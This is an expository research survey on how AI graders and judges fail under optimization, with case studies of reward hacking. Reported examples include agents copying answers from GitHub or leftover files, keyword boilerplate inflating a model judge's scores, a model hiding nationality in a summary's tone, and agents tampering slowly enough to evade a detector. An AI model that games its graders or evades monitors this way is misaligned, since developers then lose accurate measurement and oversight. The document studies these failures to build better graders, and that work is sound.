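METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agent never saw the tests, but in several runs it found the human developer's fix on GitHub, which hosted the projects. METR checked for this by hand and excluded those runs.

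Cutting off the network would have prevented these lookups, but it could also block documentation that honest work needs. A more accurate check of the groupings would not have helped, because the copied groupings were correct. A rule for failures would again have made no difference. It might help to have the agent submit the program that groups the records, which the grader could then run on new records whose groupings nobody has published.

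Isolating the grader during a run cannot help if the model already saw the answer in training. Wu and colleagues treat this exposure separately from weak tests, and note that even a hidden test may concern code that was in the training data. The developer needs tasks that the model could not have seen, because they are either new or unreleased.

### Breakdowns that count as passes

A fail-open grader can give full marks without completing any checks. Suppose the script for the sorting task records a pass whenever the testing program exits without an error code. A submitted function could then pass by ending the program normally before the first comparison. Better tests would not help, because none of them would run.

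Wu and colleagues point out that an exit code is informative only if it reflects the test results. They recommend that graders keep a list of the tests, each test's result, and the logs, so that a developer can distinguish a completed run from one that skipped tests or misread their output.

In Zheng and colleagues' collection, fail-open grading was usually the last step of a longer exploit. Among 110 exploits that began and ended with different weaknesses, 21 began with control of something that belonged to the grader and ended with a fail-open result, and another 13 began with an undeclared handoff and ended the same way. Isolation might have stopped many of these before the last step, but it would have left the fail-open rule in place. The developer still has to fix that rule, because submitted code can crash or hang without any access to the grader.

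*DeployBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents set up research software, has hidden graders that fail closed. In one task, the grader runs a training experiment itself and requires it to finish without crashing and produce new, non-empty output files. An agent that has only made the software load without errors cannot pass. Strict rules can reject good work, so the developers tested each grader on a working setup they had built independently, and all 51 setups passed.

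A developer can also look for fail-open behavior by giving the grader bad work. *Veritas* (2026), a system for generating graders, uses a probe that distinguishes a grader that crashes from one that passes an answer known to be wrong. In either case, the system tries once to repair the grader. For the sorting task, a developer could submit an empty file, a function that crashes and a function that never finishes, and check that all three fail.

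A timeout doesn't always mean the work is bad. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of Terminal-Bench results, reports that 11.8% of attempts that ran out of time passed when the work left behind was graded. The tests still ran and the work had to pass them, so this isn't fail-open grading.

The same analysis leaves out the roughly 27% of trials that ended in other infrastructure errors, such as a crashed container. This is reasonable when the evaluator is at fault. But if an agent could cause such a crash whenever it was about to fail, leaving out those trials would raise its average. A good rule therefore has to consider what caused the failure as well as whether the tests finished.

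### Bad work that meets the criterion

The empty list passes the sorting test even when every check runs correctly and the model has no access to the answers. The test lacks *semantic adequacy*, the last of Zheng and colleagues' seven conditions. They describe failures of this condition, which include copied answers as well as weak tests, as the largest class of real reward hacking.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two ways tests can be too weak. They may never run the code that matters, or they may run it but accept a superficially correct result. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example of the first problem from a SWE-bench task about Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task concerned a function that makes special characters safe to display, but a complete fix also required changing a second function, which turns web addresses into links. The tests checked only the first function's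 output, so a patch could pass without changing the second.

Several studies have re-evaluated patches that passed SWE-bench's hidden tests, using other standards. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compared each patch's behavior with that of the developer's own fix, then inspected a sample of the differing patches by hand. *UTBoost* (2025) ran additional tests. Ma and colleagues wrote a formal specification for each task, an exact mathematical statement of what the code must do, and looked for inputs on which a patch violated it. METR (2026) asked project maintainers whether they would accept the patches.

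| Source | Second standard | Passing patches that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* | Comparison with the developer's fix, then inspection | An estimated 11.0% |
| *UTBoost* | Additional tests | 92 of 584 (15.7%), on 26 tasks with weak tests |
| Ma and colleagues | Formal specification | About a quarter of those by Claude Opus 4.8 |
| METR | Maintainers' decisions | Roughly half, after adjusting for noise |

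The percentages are not directly comparable because the studies used different models, tasks and standards. The first three looked for incorrect behavior, while METR's maintainers could also reject working code for being badly written.

The 11.0% estimate is uncertain because the inspectors could not decide whether 51 patches, about two-thirds of their sample, were correct. If some of those were wrong, the true share would be higher. Running every test the developers had written would still have missed 11 of the 22 patches that the inspectors found incorrect.

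Formal specifications can also let wrong code through. A proof can show that code meets a specification for every permitted input, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that nothing can guarantee the specification matches what the user meant. When they asked Opus 4.8 to write its own specifications, only 56% passed their audit. Most of the faulty ones constrained only part of the required behavior, as the original sorting test does.

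METR's study is the most direct comparison with how people judge code in practice. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody told the maintainers whether a patch came from a person or a model. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, but approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the automated grader's average score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' average.

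The maintainers rejected some patches over style or project conventions, but rejected others because they did not fix the problem or broke other code. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognized some of the human patches. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after review. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and newer models may do better.

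METR's earlier study found an even larger gap, though on very few patches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests in 38% of its runs. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and found none that a project could accept as it stood. The tests included with the four passing submissions were all inadequate, and one of the four also lacked core functionality. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four acceptable. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects had unusually high standards.

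A poorly documented function that works arguably deserves to pass if the score measures only whether the function works. The pass becomes a grading error when a developer reads the score as the share of patches that a project could use. Most of these patches don't look like attempts to cheat, but a developer who trained a model on the test results would still reward a poor patch that passed as much as a good one.

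Some differences in quality cannot appear in a test's results. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the model had to send every warning through one new function. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others separately. A later change to the function could then affect only the first line, and the solution failed the maintainer's criteria. Because the output was the same either way, detecting the problem requires reading the code.

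Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores count incorrect behavior and poor quality together, so they do not show how many patches passed the tests but failed on quality. They also come from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of a later version, rates the benchmark "Not enough info".

Maintainers' approval is not a perfect standard either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' fixes that were meant to make software faster. In most of the accepted fixes that included tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so they gave little evidence that the fix had worked.

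Tighter isolation would not have changed any of these verdicts on the code. A rule for crashes would not have changed them either, since the tests ran and the patches passed. Only a better criterion could have rejected the bad patches, and it would also have to accept correct alternatives. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches differed in their code from the developer's fix, so a grader that required an exact match would have rejected all 45.

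### How much of this is incomplete isolation?

It is largely fair to object that the theorem-proving and entity-resolution cases show only that the isolation had gaps. Zheng and colleagues' own analysis partly supports this objection, since it traces the first exploit to the agent's control over a grader setting and the second to exposed answers. A grader that refused the agent's setting would have stopped the false proof, and a network block would have stopped the agent from downloading the answers.

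Their collection also includes a clear case of incomplete isolation. An agent could not write to a protected folder, but it discovered that the service managing its container accepted commands without a password, and it used the service to place its answer in the folder. The grader rejected the file, so the agent gained nothing, but the service should never have been open to it. A developer can block that access without knowing anything about the task.

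The theorem-proving and entity-resolution cases are different because closing the gap requires some understanding of the task. Someone has to know which parts of a proof file can change what the kernel checks. Similarly, if a task requires web research, someone has to decide which pages are legitimate evidence and which give away the answer. Isolation can only enforce these decisions after someone has made them. It also cannot remove an answer that the model learned in training.

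The objection does not apply to fail-open grading or weak criteria, which none of the six mechanisms in Zheng and colleagues' comparison removed. Isolation can guarantee that a score came from the intended grader and that nobody altered it afterward, but not that the work deserved the score.

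## Why can isolation not protect a judge who has to read the work?

Many tasks, such as writing a legal memo or a summary, have no test file, so a person or another model usually has to read the output and decide how good it is. An *embedded judge* is a person or model that has to take in the graded model's output to score it. That output is therefore both the work being graded and a message to the judge.

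Suppose the developer drops the tests from the sorting task and asks a programmer to read the function instead. The model submits the function that returns an empty list, with a confident note about why the design is safe. A hurried programmer could approve it even if the developer has locked every file and signed every record.

### Closing the channel would end the grading

The argument that isolation cannot fix this rests on three premises:

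1. The verdict depends on the work. A judge who gave the same score to every submission would not be measuring anything.
2. The model chooses the work.
3. The judge overrates some work that the model can produce.

If all three hold, the model can get an undeserved score by submitting the kind of work the judge overrates. Isolation could prevent this only by keeping the work from the judge or by keeping the model from choosing what to submit, and either way the score would no longer measure the model's work. The developer's only defense is therefore to improve the judge so that it overrates less work.

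In Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, an agent can affect its score through the grader's parameters or through the work it submits. Isolation can block the first route, but the developer has to leave the second open because honest work also earns its score that way.

The third premise needs some care, because not every grading error gives the model an opportunity. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, considers a grader whose score $\hat{R}$ is always too high by the same amount:

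$$\hat{R} = R + c,$$

where $R$ is the score the work deserves and $c$ is a constant. Every number is wrong, but the grader still ranks all outputs correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring output doesn't favor bad work. The harmful errors are uneven ones, which put worse work above better work.

The model also has to produce the overrated work often enough for it to matter. Suppose a developer samples $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. If each output has a probability $p$ of falling into a blind spot, the chance that at least one does is

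$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, a single output is very unlikely to exploit the blind spot, but 700 outputs have about an even chance of including one that does. If the judge gives that output the top score, the search selects it. A judge can therefore be reliable on ordinary outputs and much less reliable on outputs that a search has selected. Training can have a similar effect by making overrated outputs more common.

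### A proof checker also reads the work

A grader can read its input and still be safe. The kernel that checks Lean proofs reads every step of a submission, and the model chooses those steps. A persuasive comment in the file makes no difference, because the kernel only checks whether each step follows from its rules. As long as the kernel has no bugs, it accepts no invalid proof, so the third premise is false for the kernel.

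The invalid proof in Zheng and colleagues' collection is not a counterexample, because the kernel never checked it.

A proof checker is safe to the extent that it is accurate, and it is accurate because it answers a narrow question. Someone still has to read the theorem to decide whether it matches what the user wanted, as with formal specifications for code. If that person's verdict determines the score, they are an embedded judge.

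Most work that needs an embedded judge has no equivalent of the kernel's rules. For example, there is no complete list of steps that make a memo good. For such work, the third premise is an empirical claim about how often judges make mistakes that a model can exploit.

### Model judges and human judges

When the judge is a model, the developer can lock its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. The developer can also keep the weights on a separate machine, where nothing the graded model writes will alter them. The work enters only the judge's context, the text it processes to reach a verdict. The developer can clear the context afterward, so the judge is unchanged when it grades the next submission.

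Isolation prevents an optimizer from changing the judge's parameters, but it also preserves the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly passes a certain style of explanation today, it will probably do so tomorrow, which gives the optimizer a fixed weakness to exploit.

Reading the work may change what a human judge believes or wants, and the change can last into the next verdict. In Everitt and colleagues' notation, part of $\Theta$ is in the judge's head, and the agent can reach it through the work. They mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotional states to get more likes. If this is true and the algorithms are supposed to provide useful content, Everitt and colleagues would count it as reward tampering that already happens.

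A developer cannot keep a person's beliefs from changing, and often should not want to. A reviewer who learns from a memo that a law has changed ought to grade the memo differently. Everitt and colleagues count influence on the reward function as tampering only if it breaks the conditions under which the user expected that function to be correct. For a human judge, one such condition might be that the work informs them without misleading them. Enforcing that condition would require someone to tell sound arguments from misleading ones, which is already the judge's job.

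Human raters may not have a settled standard for isolation to protect. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people who rate model outputs often construct their preferences on the spot from cues in the context. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from existing datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. They were not studying manipulation by a model, but if people form judgments partly from cues, the work they are reading is an obvious source of them.

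### A judge that liked certain words

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes one failure that isolation stops and one that it doesn't. Both come from a single project, in which Wahi spent several months running systems that improve their own prompts, mostly for reviewing contracts. In these systems, one language model rewrites an agent's instructions, graders (including other language models) score the agent's output, and the system keeps changes that raise the score.

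In early runs, the agents had tools for reading files, and their workspaces still contained results from previous evaluations. The agents found the expected answers in these files and copied them, scoring 100% on a set of 47 contract cases. After Wahi removed the file tools and deleted the old results, the score was 68.1%. On five smaller sets, agents also scored 100% when they could read the answers, and between 35.3% and 88.9% when they couldn't.

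A mistake in the test set exposed the copying. The expected answer for one case treated an ordinary period as a fatal contract violation, which no honest review would have done, yet the agents that scored 100% had passed this case too. A sandbox without file tools or old results makes this way of cheating impossible.

In the other failure, a judge compared the agent's explanation of a contract defect with a human reviewer's and gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The optimizer changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change.

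A sandbox would not have prevented this, because the agent did not need any forbidden files. The keywords were in the explanation, which the judge had to read. Hiding the judge's instructions might not have been enough either, because an optimizer can learn from scores alone, as it can with hidden tests.

Wahi attributes every observation in the paper to one system, PROCTOR, so the two failures come from the same project, but they are not a matched experiment. Wahi doesn't say which set of cases produced the keyword result and gives no figures for the unchanged precision.

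The two pass rates, 23.1% and 80.0%, apparently cover different numbers of cases, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Wahi scored explanations this way only on sets of at most 19 cases, and no single set that small can give both rates. The results also come from single runs with one family of models, and Wahi has not released the system. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites the same keyword case, so it doesn't add a second observation.

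The judges also made errors that no optimizer had searched for. One program kept allocating memory without releasing any, which would eventually crash it. A judge gave the program 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. Another judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge described the error handling as defensive. It had noticed the relevant code but assessed it wrongly, so telling it to read more carefully might not have helped.

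The judge was too lenient in both errors. Wahi points out that a consistent bias is more dangerous than random noise when an optimizer is involved, because the optimizer can learn to exploit the bias. If a judge regularly mistakes tidy code for safe code, a system optimized for high scores can learn to produce tidy code whether or not it is safe.

PROCTOR contains another judge, called the Teacher, that reads proposed changes to the prompt before the system applies them. The Teacher is well isolated, since it has no tools, cannot see the file system, and starts afresh in each round. But of 13 changes that the system's automatic checks rejected or reversed, six had the Teacher's approval and then lowered the measured pass rate. One cut it from 88.9% to 33.3%.

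Wahi attributes these mistakes to the Teacher reading the text of a change without being able to see how the change will work in practice. Isolating the Teacher also doesn't stop the optimizer from learning about it, because the optimizer can revise a rejected change up to three times and remembers the earlier objections. An approved revision may therefore suit the Teacher better without being a better change.

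### GPT-4o and users who liked the answers

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. The model flattered users to please them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on April 25 and began reversing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training reward combined several signals, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

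Nothing in either account suggests that the model interfered with the buttons or the data. Users presumably pressed thumbs-up because they liked an answer, and the system recorded their ratings correctly. Sycophancy was a grading failure here because people can like an answer that isn't good for them. Better security around the feedback data might have made its delivery more reliable, but the ratings would have been the same.

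OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar weakness. The company gave the update to a small number of users, compared their reactions with reactions to the existing model, and found that they seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

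The testers' reaction shows that the error came from a particular way of asking people. Experts who spend a long time with a model may notice something that a user rating one answer misses. The third premise requires only that the judge whose verdict counts makes an exploitable mistake, even if other judges would not.

The episode is fairly weak evidence of what caused the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish a comparison between versions with and without the thumbs-up signal.

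Experiments on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) show how immediate ratings can mislead. RLHF usually means training a reward model on people's judgments and then training a language model to score well with it. *RLHS* (2025) ran an online study with 200 participants and ten shopping scenarios, in which people rated an AI assistant's help and decided whether to keep or return what they had bought. The assistant trained on immediate feedback scored slightly higher than its competitor on immediate satisfaction, but satisfaction with it fell significantly when people judged it in hindsight. The first rating was wrong without any tampering, because people gave it before they knew how the purchase would turn out.

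*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that higher ratings and misleading language can increase together. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating of 5, but the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language measured in a shopping task. On a set of political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%, with smaller increases in unverified claims and *paltering* (using true statements to mislead).

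### An experiment on wrong answers, and a failed replication

If a model can find and exploit a judge's errors, training it to win the judge's approval should make its bad work harder for people to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small models that are now several generations old. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

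They trained the question-answering model in two ways. In one, the reward model imitated people's judgments on the same kind of task, and in the other, it learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because they had noticed that human graders mostly wrote a few simple tests.

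Real people then graded outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues paid both groups more for correct verdicts, which they determined from untimed human judgments and much larger sets of tests.

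| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval, all outputs | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The graders worked at least as hard as before. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after the models were trained (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

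The question-answering models had fabricated evidence even before training, but afterward their fabrications were more convincing and their arguments more consistent. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Graders who could not follow the code had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

The model never saw the tests the graders wrote. Hiding tests had nearly eliminated cheating on the impossible coding tasks, but it gave less protection here because the graders' tests were simple and the model had learned to satisfy simple tests in general.

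Wen and colleagues also trained models on the accurate reward, and these models misled people far less often when they were wrong. This supports the point about proof checkers, since people read the work in both cases and the difference was the accuracy of the training reward.

However, a later review by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on the experiment. They examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They fixed the problems in one experiment, reran it, and found no evidence for the original claim, but they did not rerun the others. In a post about the same work, they say they are not questioning the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

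The rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does. They may still show how often people approve wrong work after a model has exploited a bad reward, because the graders judged real outputs. But after the failed replication, it is unclear whether properly implemented training would produce such outputs. The failure also weakens the comparison with the accurate reward.

### Persuasion without grading

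More recent evidence shows how strongly current models can influence readers when instructed to persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, each person rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who helped choose the topics and had paid time to prepare. The AI moved people's ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

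The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and replied almost instantly. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and its advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

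The participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A reader who grades a long answer by how informative it seems could make the same mistake.

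The influence extended to behavior as well as stated opinions. In the last experiment, participants could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, an AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, while professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues studied persuasion rather than grading. They told the models to persuade, whereas a model in training would have to develop persuasive habits because those habits raised its score. Nobody asked the participants to find errors or paid them for correct verdicts, and a political position usually has no answer key. A trained grader with time and sources might do much better than these participants. The paper mentions that AI systems could sway the people who audit them, but the experiments do not test this.

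In the study, a single conversation with the AI still had a small but detectable effect on people's attitudes months later. Among participants in the first three experiments who answered again after five to ten months, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Someone who grades a model's output every day would have far more exposure, but the study did not measure the effect of repeated exposure.

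## Which parts of a human or model judge's work can be isolated?

A judge has to read the work, but a developer can keep the model away from almost everything else that goes into a verdict. Isolation is therefore still useful when a person or another model grades the sorting function. It just covers a limited set of failures:

| What the developer isolates | What this prevents | What can still go wrong |
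|---|---|---|
| The judge's instructions and, for a model judge, its weights | The model rewrites the criteria or alters the judge | The criteria or the judge were already wrong |
| Stored verdicts | The model changes a score after the judge has given it | The judge gave the wrong score |
| Labels that train a reward model | The model adds, deletes or edits people's judgments | People sincerely preferred the worse answer |
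| The choice of what to judge | The model shows the judge only its best work | The judge misjudges the sample |
| Evidence of what the work does | The model gives a false account of the results | The judge misreads the evidence |

Instructions, verdicts and labels are usually files, so the measures that protect a test suite can protect them too. The choice of what to judge also needs a rule. If a model writes twenty memos and picks the one the judge sees, the score reflects its best memo. A developer who wants to know about its typical memo has to pick one at random for the judge.

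Independent evidence probably helps the judge most. In the sorting task, the developer could run the function on a few lists and show the judge the results. The judge might still see the model's confident note, but would also see that the function returned an empty list for [3, 1, 2]. This partly improves the grader, since the judge knows more, but it only works if the model cannot alter the results.

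### Asking about an action the model did not take

Restricting access to the grader does little when the model's ordinary actions can affect the feedback, as when an assistant gradually changes how its user rates it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a training method for this situation in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. The model may still be able to interfere with its feedback, but under certain conditions training does not reward it for doing so.

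In their setup, a supervisor considers an action's long-term consequences when giving it an approval score. The model can then learn *myopically*, meaning that training favors whichever action gets the most approval now and ignores later scores. In ordinary approval training, the supervisor scores the action the model has just taken, so an action that tampers with the feedback also corrupts its own score.

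*Decoupled approval* breaks this link by drawing two actions independently from the model's policy. The model executes one of them, $a$, and the supervisor scores the other, $k$. Training then adjusts the probability of $k$:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\tilde{d}\;\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)}{\partial \theta}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\Delta\theta$ is the change training makes to them, $\alpha$ is the size of the training step, and $\tilde{d}$ is the recorded approval, including any effect of tampering. The last term is the direction of parameter change that makes $k$ more likely in situation $s$. Ordinary approval training uses the same rule with $k=a$.

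Suppose that a model can either write a function or press a button that adds 10 points to whatever score is recorded next. The supervisor gives writing a 1 and pressing the button a 0, and the model currently chooses each half the time. Under decoupled approval, four cases are equally likely:

| Action executed | Action scored | True approval | Recorded approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Write | 1 | 1 |
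| Write | Press | 0 | 0 |
| Press | Write | 1 | 11 |
| Press | Press | 0 | 10 |

In ordinary training the two actions always match, so writing earns 1 and pressing the button earns 10. With decoupling, writing earns 6 on average and pressing the button earns 5. The button inflates both averages by the same amount, so writing keeps its true lead of one point.

The update rule gives the same answer. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds of writing, so that at even odds the last term is $+\tfrac12$ when the supervisor scores writing and $-\tfrac12$ when the supervisor scores pressing. The average ordinary update is

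$$\alpha\left(\tfrac12\cdot 1\cdot\tfrac12-\tfrac12\cdot 10\cdot\tfrac12\right)=-2.25\,\alpha,$$

which makes pressing the button more likely. The average decoupled update is

$$\tfrac{\alpha}{4}\left(1\cdot\tfrac12-0\cdot\tfrac12+11\cdot\tfrac12-10\cdot\tfrac12\right)=+0.25\,\alpha,$$

exactly what it would be if the button did nothing. A single update can still point the wrong way, for example when the model presses the button and the supervisor scores pressing. Such errors cancel out only over many updates.

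Uesato and colleagues prove the general result for tampering that adds the same amount to every action's score. They acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real situations. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own scores.

If the button worked that way, writing would earn 1 on average and pressing 5, so training would favor pressing. But if the model pressed the button less than a tenth of the time, pressing would earn less than 1 on average, and training would favor writing. This fits their suspicion that decoupling can still work when such actions are rare enough.

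### The experiment and a later test on language models

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D environment where the agent had to collect apples, including a large one behind a locked door. The environment recorded feedback as the distance between paired blocks, so the agent could change its recorded feedback by moving a block. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

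They trained agents with two standard algorithms: Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is, and a policy gradient, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, as in the update rule above.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
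| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows an agent with a perfectly isolated reward. It had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% presumably comes from accidents. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval did no worse. Most of the improvement over ordinary reward came from switching to approval, before any decoupling. Agents trained on plain approval tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but did not go looking for them. If the blocks had been farther from the route, decoupling might have been unnecessary.

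The tampering detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

This 2020 experiment was small, with two training runs for most agents and a simulated supervisor. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested a simpler separation on two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each model did a task and then graded its own answer. In one condition, that grade was the reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward was an outside score instead.

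When Llama-3.1-8B's self-grades set its reward, it gave its summaries nearly full marks (about 0.95), although their measured accuracy was about 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when the reward came from outside. When the self-grades did not affect the reward, they still exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when they set it. A developer who used those grades to decide whether to release the model would still be misled. Africa and Ting did not have a judge score a separately sampled action, so their results support keeping verdicts out of the model's control but do not test decoupled approval.

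Neither kind of separation corrects a mistaken judge. The simulated supervisor in REALab used a network trained with the true rewards, so its approval was a good guide to the task. If a programmer approves of the function that returns an empty list, decoupled approval will teach the model to write it. Uesato and colleagues note that decoupled approval may also be harder to give, because the supervisor has to imagine the results of an action the model did not take.

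Decoupling helps even less when the action is text. A judge has to read a memo to score it, so any persuasive effect the memo has can act on the judge during the query, even if the model never sends the memo to anyone.

### What the judge would have said

Everitt and colleagues describe a more ambitious way to protect a judge's opinion, called *uninfluenceable learning*, in which the agent's actions should not change, on average, which reward function it learns. In one version, the agent treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed goal, which requires the designer to specify correctly how feedback relates to that goal. Another version uses a *counterfactual reward function*, which is the one the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. On the rocks-and-diamonds board, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts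 that the user would then have corrected the grader to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds and gains nothing by avoiding the user. The guarantee assumes that the reward function depends only on the state of the world, affects the world only through the agent's actions, and carries no information about how the world will change. The agent must also be able to predict the user's response, which requires people to form their judgments in the same way in the real and imagined cases. Even then, the agent will collect rocks if the user would have preferred them under the safe policy, and it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy, or press the user too hard for information.

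### Removing the reward for setting up a later verdict

A model that works in several steps can influence a judge by preparing the ground. It might write an easy test in one step and pass it in the next. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this *multi-step reward hacking*, because at least two steps are needed and neither is enough by itself. Their method is short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains each action only on the immediate reward plus an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later:

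$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_i,a_i)=r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards as well as the immediate one. MONA leaves out the later rewards, so the agent gains nothing by making its future work easier to pass. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that the agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. It therefore still has an incentive to mislead the person approving the current step.

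One MONA experiment closely resembles the sorting task. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases, which another model scored for correctness but not for coverage. The first model then wrote code, which was scored on those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. For a sorting function, such a test might check only that an empty list comes back empty, which a function that always returns an empty list would pass. With the same rewards, the MONA-trained model had a lower observed score but did better on held-out tests.

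In another experiment, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from its summary alone. Nationality perfectly predicted the right answer in the data. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide the nationality in its wording, for example by describing the same finances more negatively, but the MONA-trained model did not. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality, but this may have mattered little, because the ordinary model still hid the information when Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty.

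In the third experiment, a gridworld, an agent could collect a reward twice by blocking a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original released data that an ordinary agent ended up cheating 91.5% of the time and a MONA agent never did. But that MONA agent learned from perfect approval. When Heath replaced this with approval from a learned classifier, the agent in the best run never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent had probably not learned enough to do the task or to cheat.

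MONA only works if approval reflects whether a plan looks good in advance. Farquhar and colleagues tried having a frozen copy of the model make a loan decision from each summary and scoring the summary by that decision, an idea they relate to decoupled approval. Reward hacking returned because the model learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, which influenced the frozen copy's decisions.

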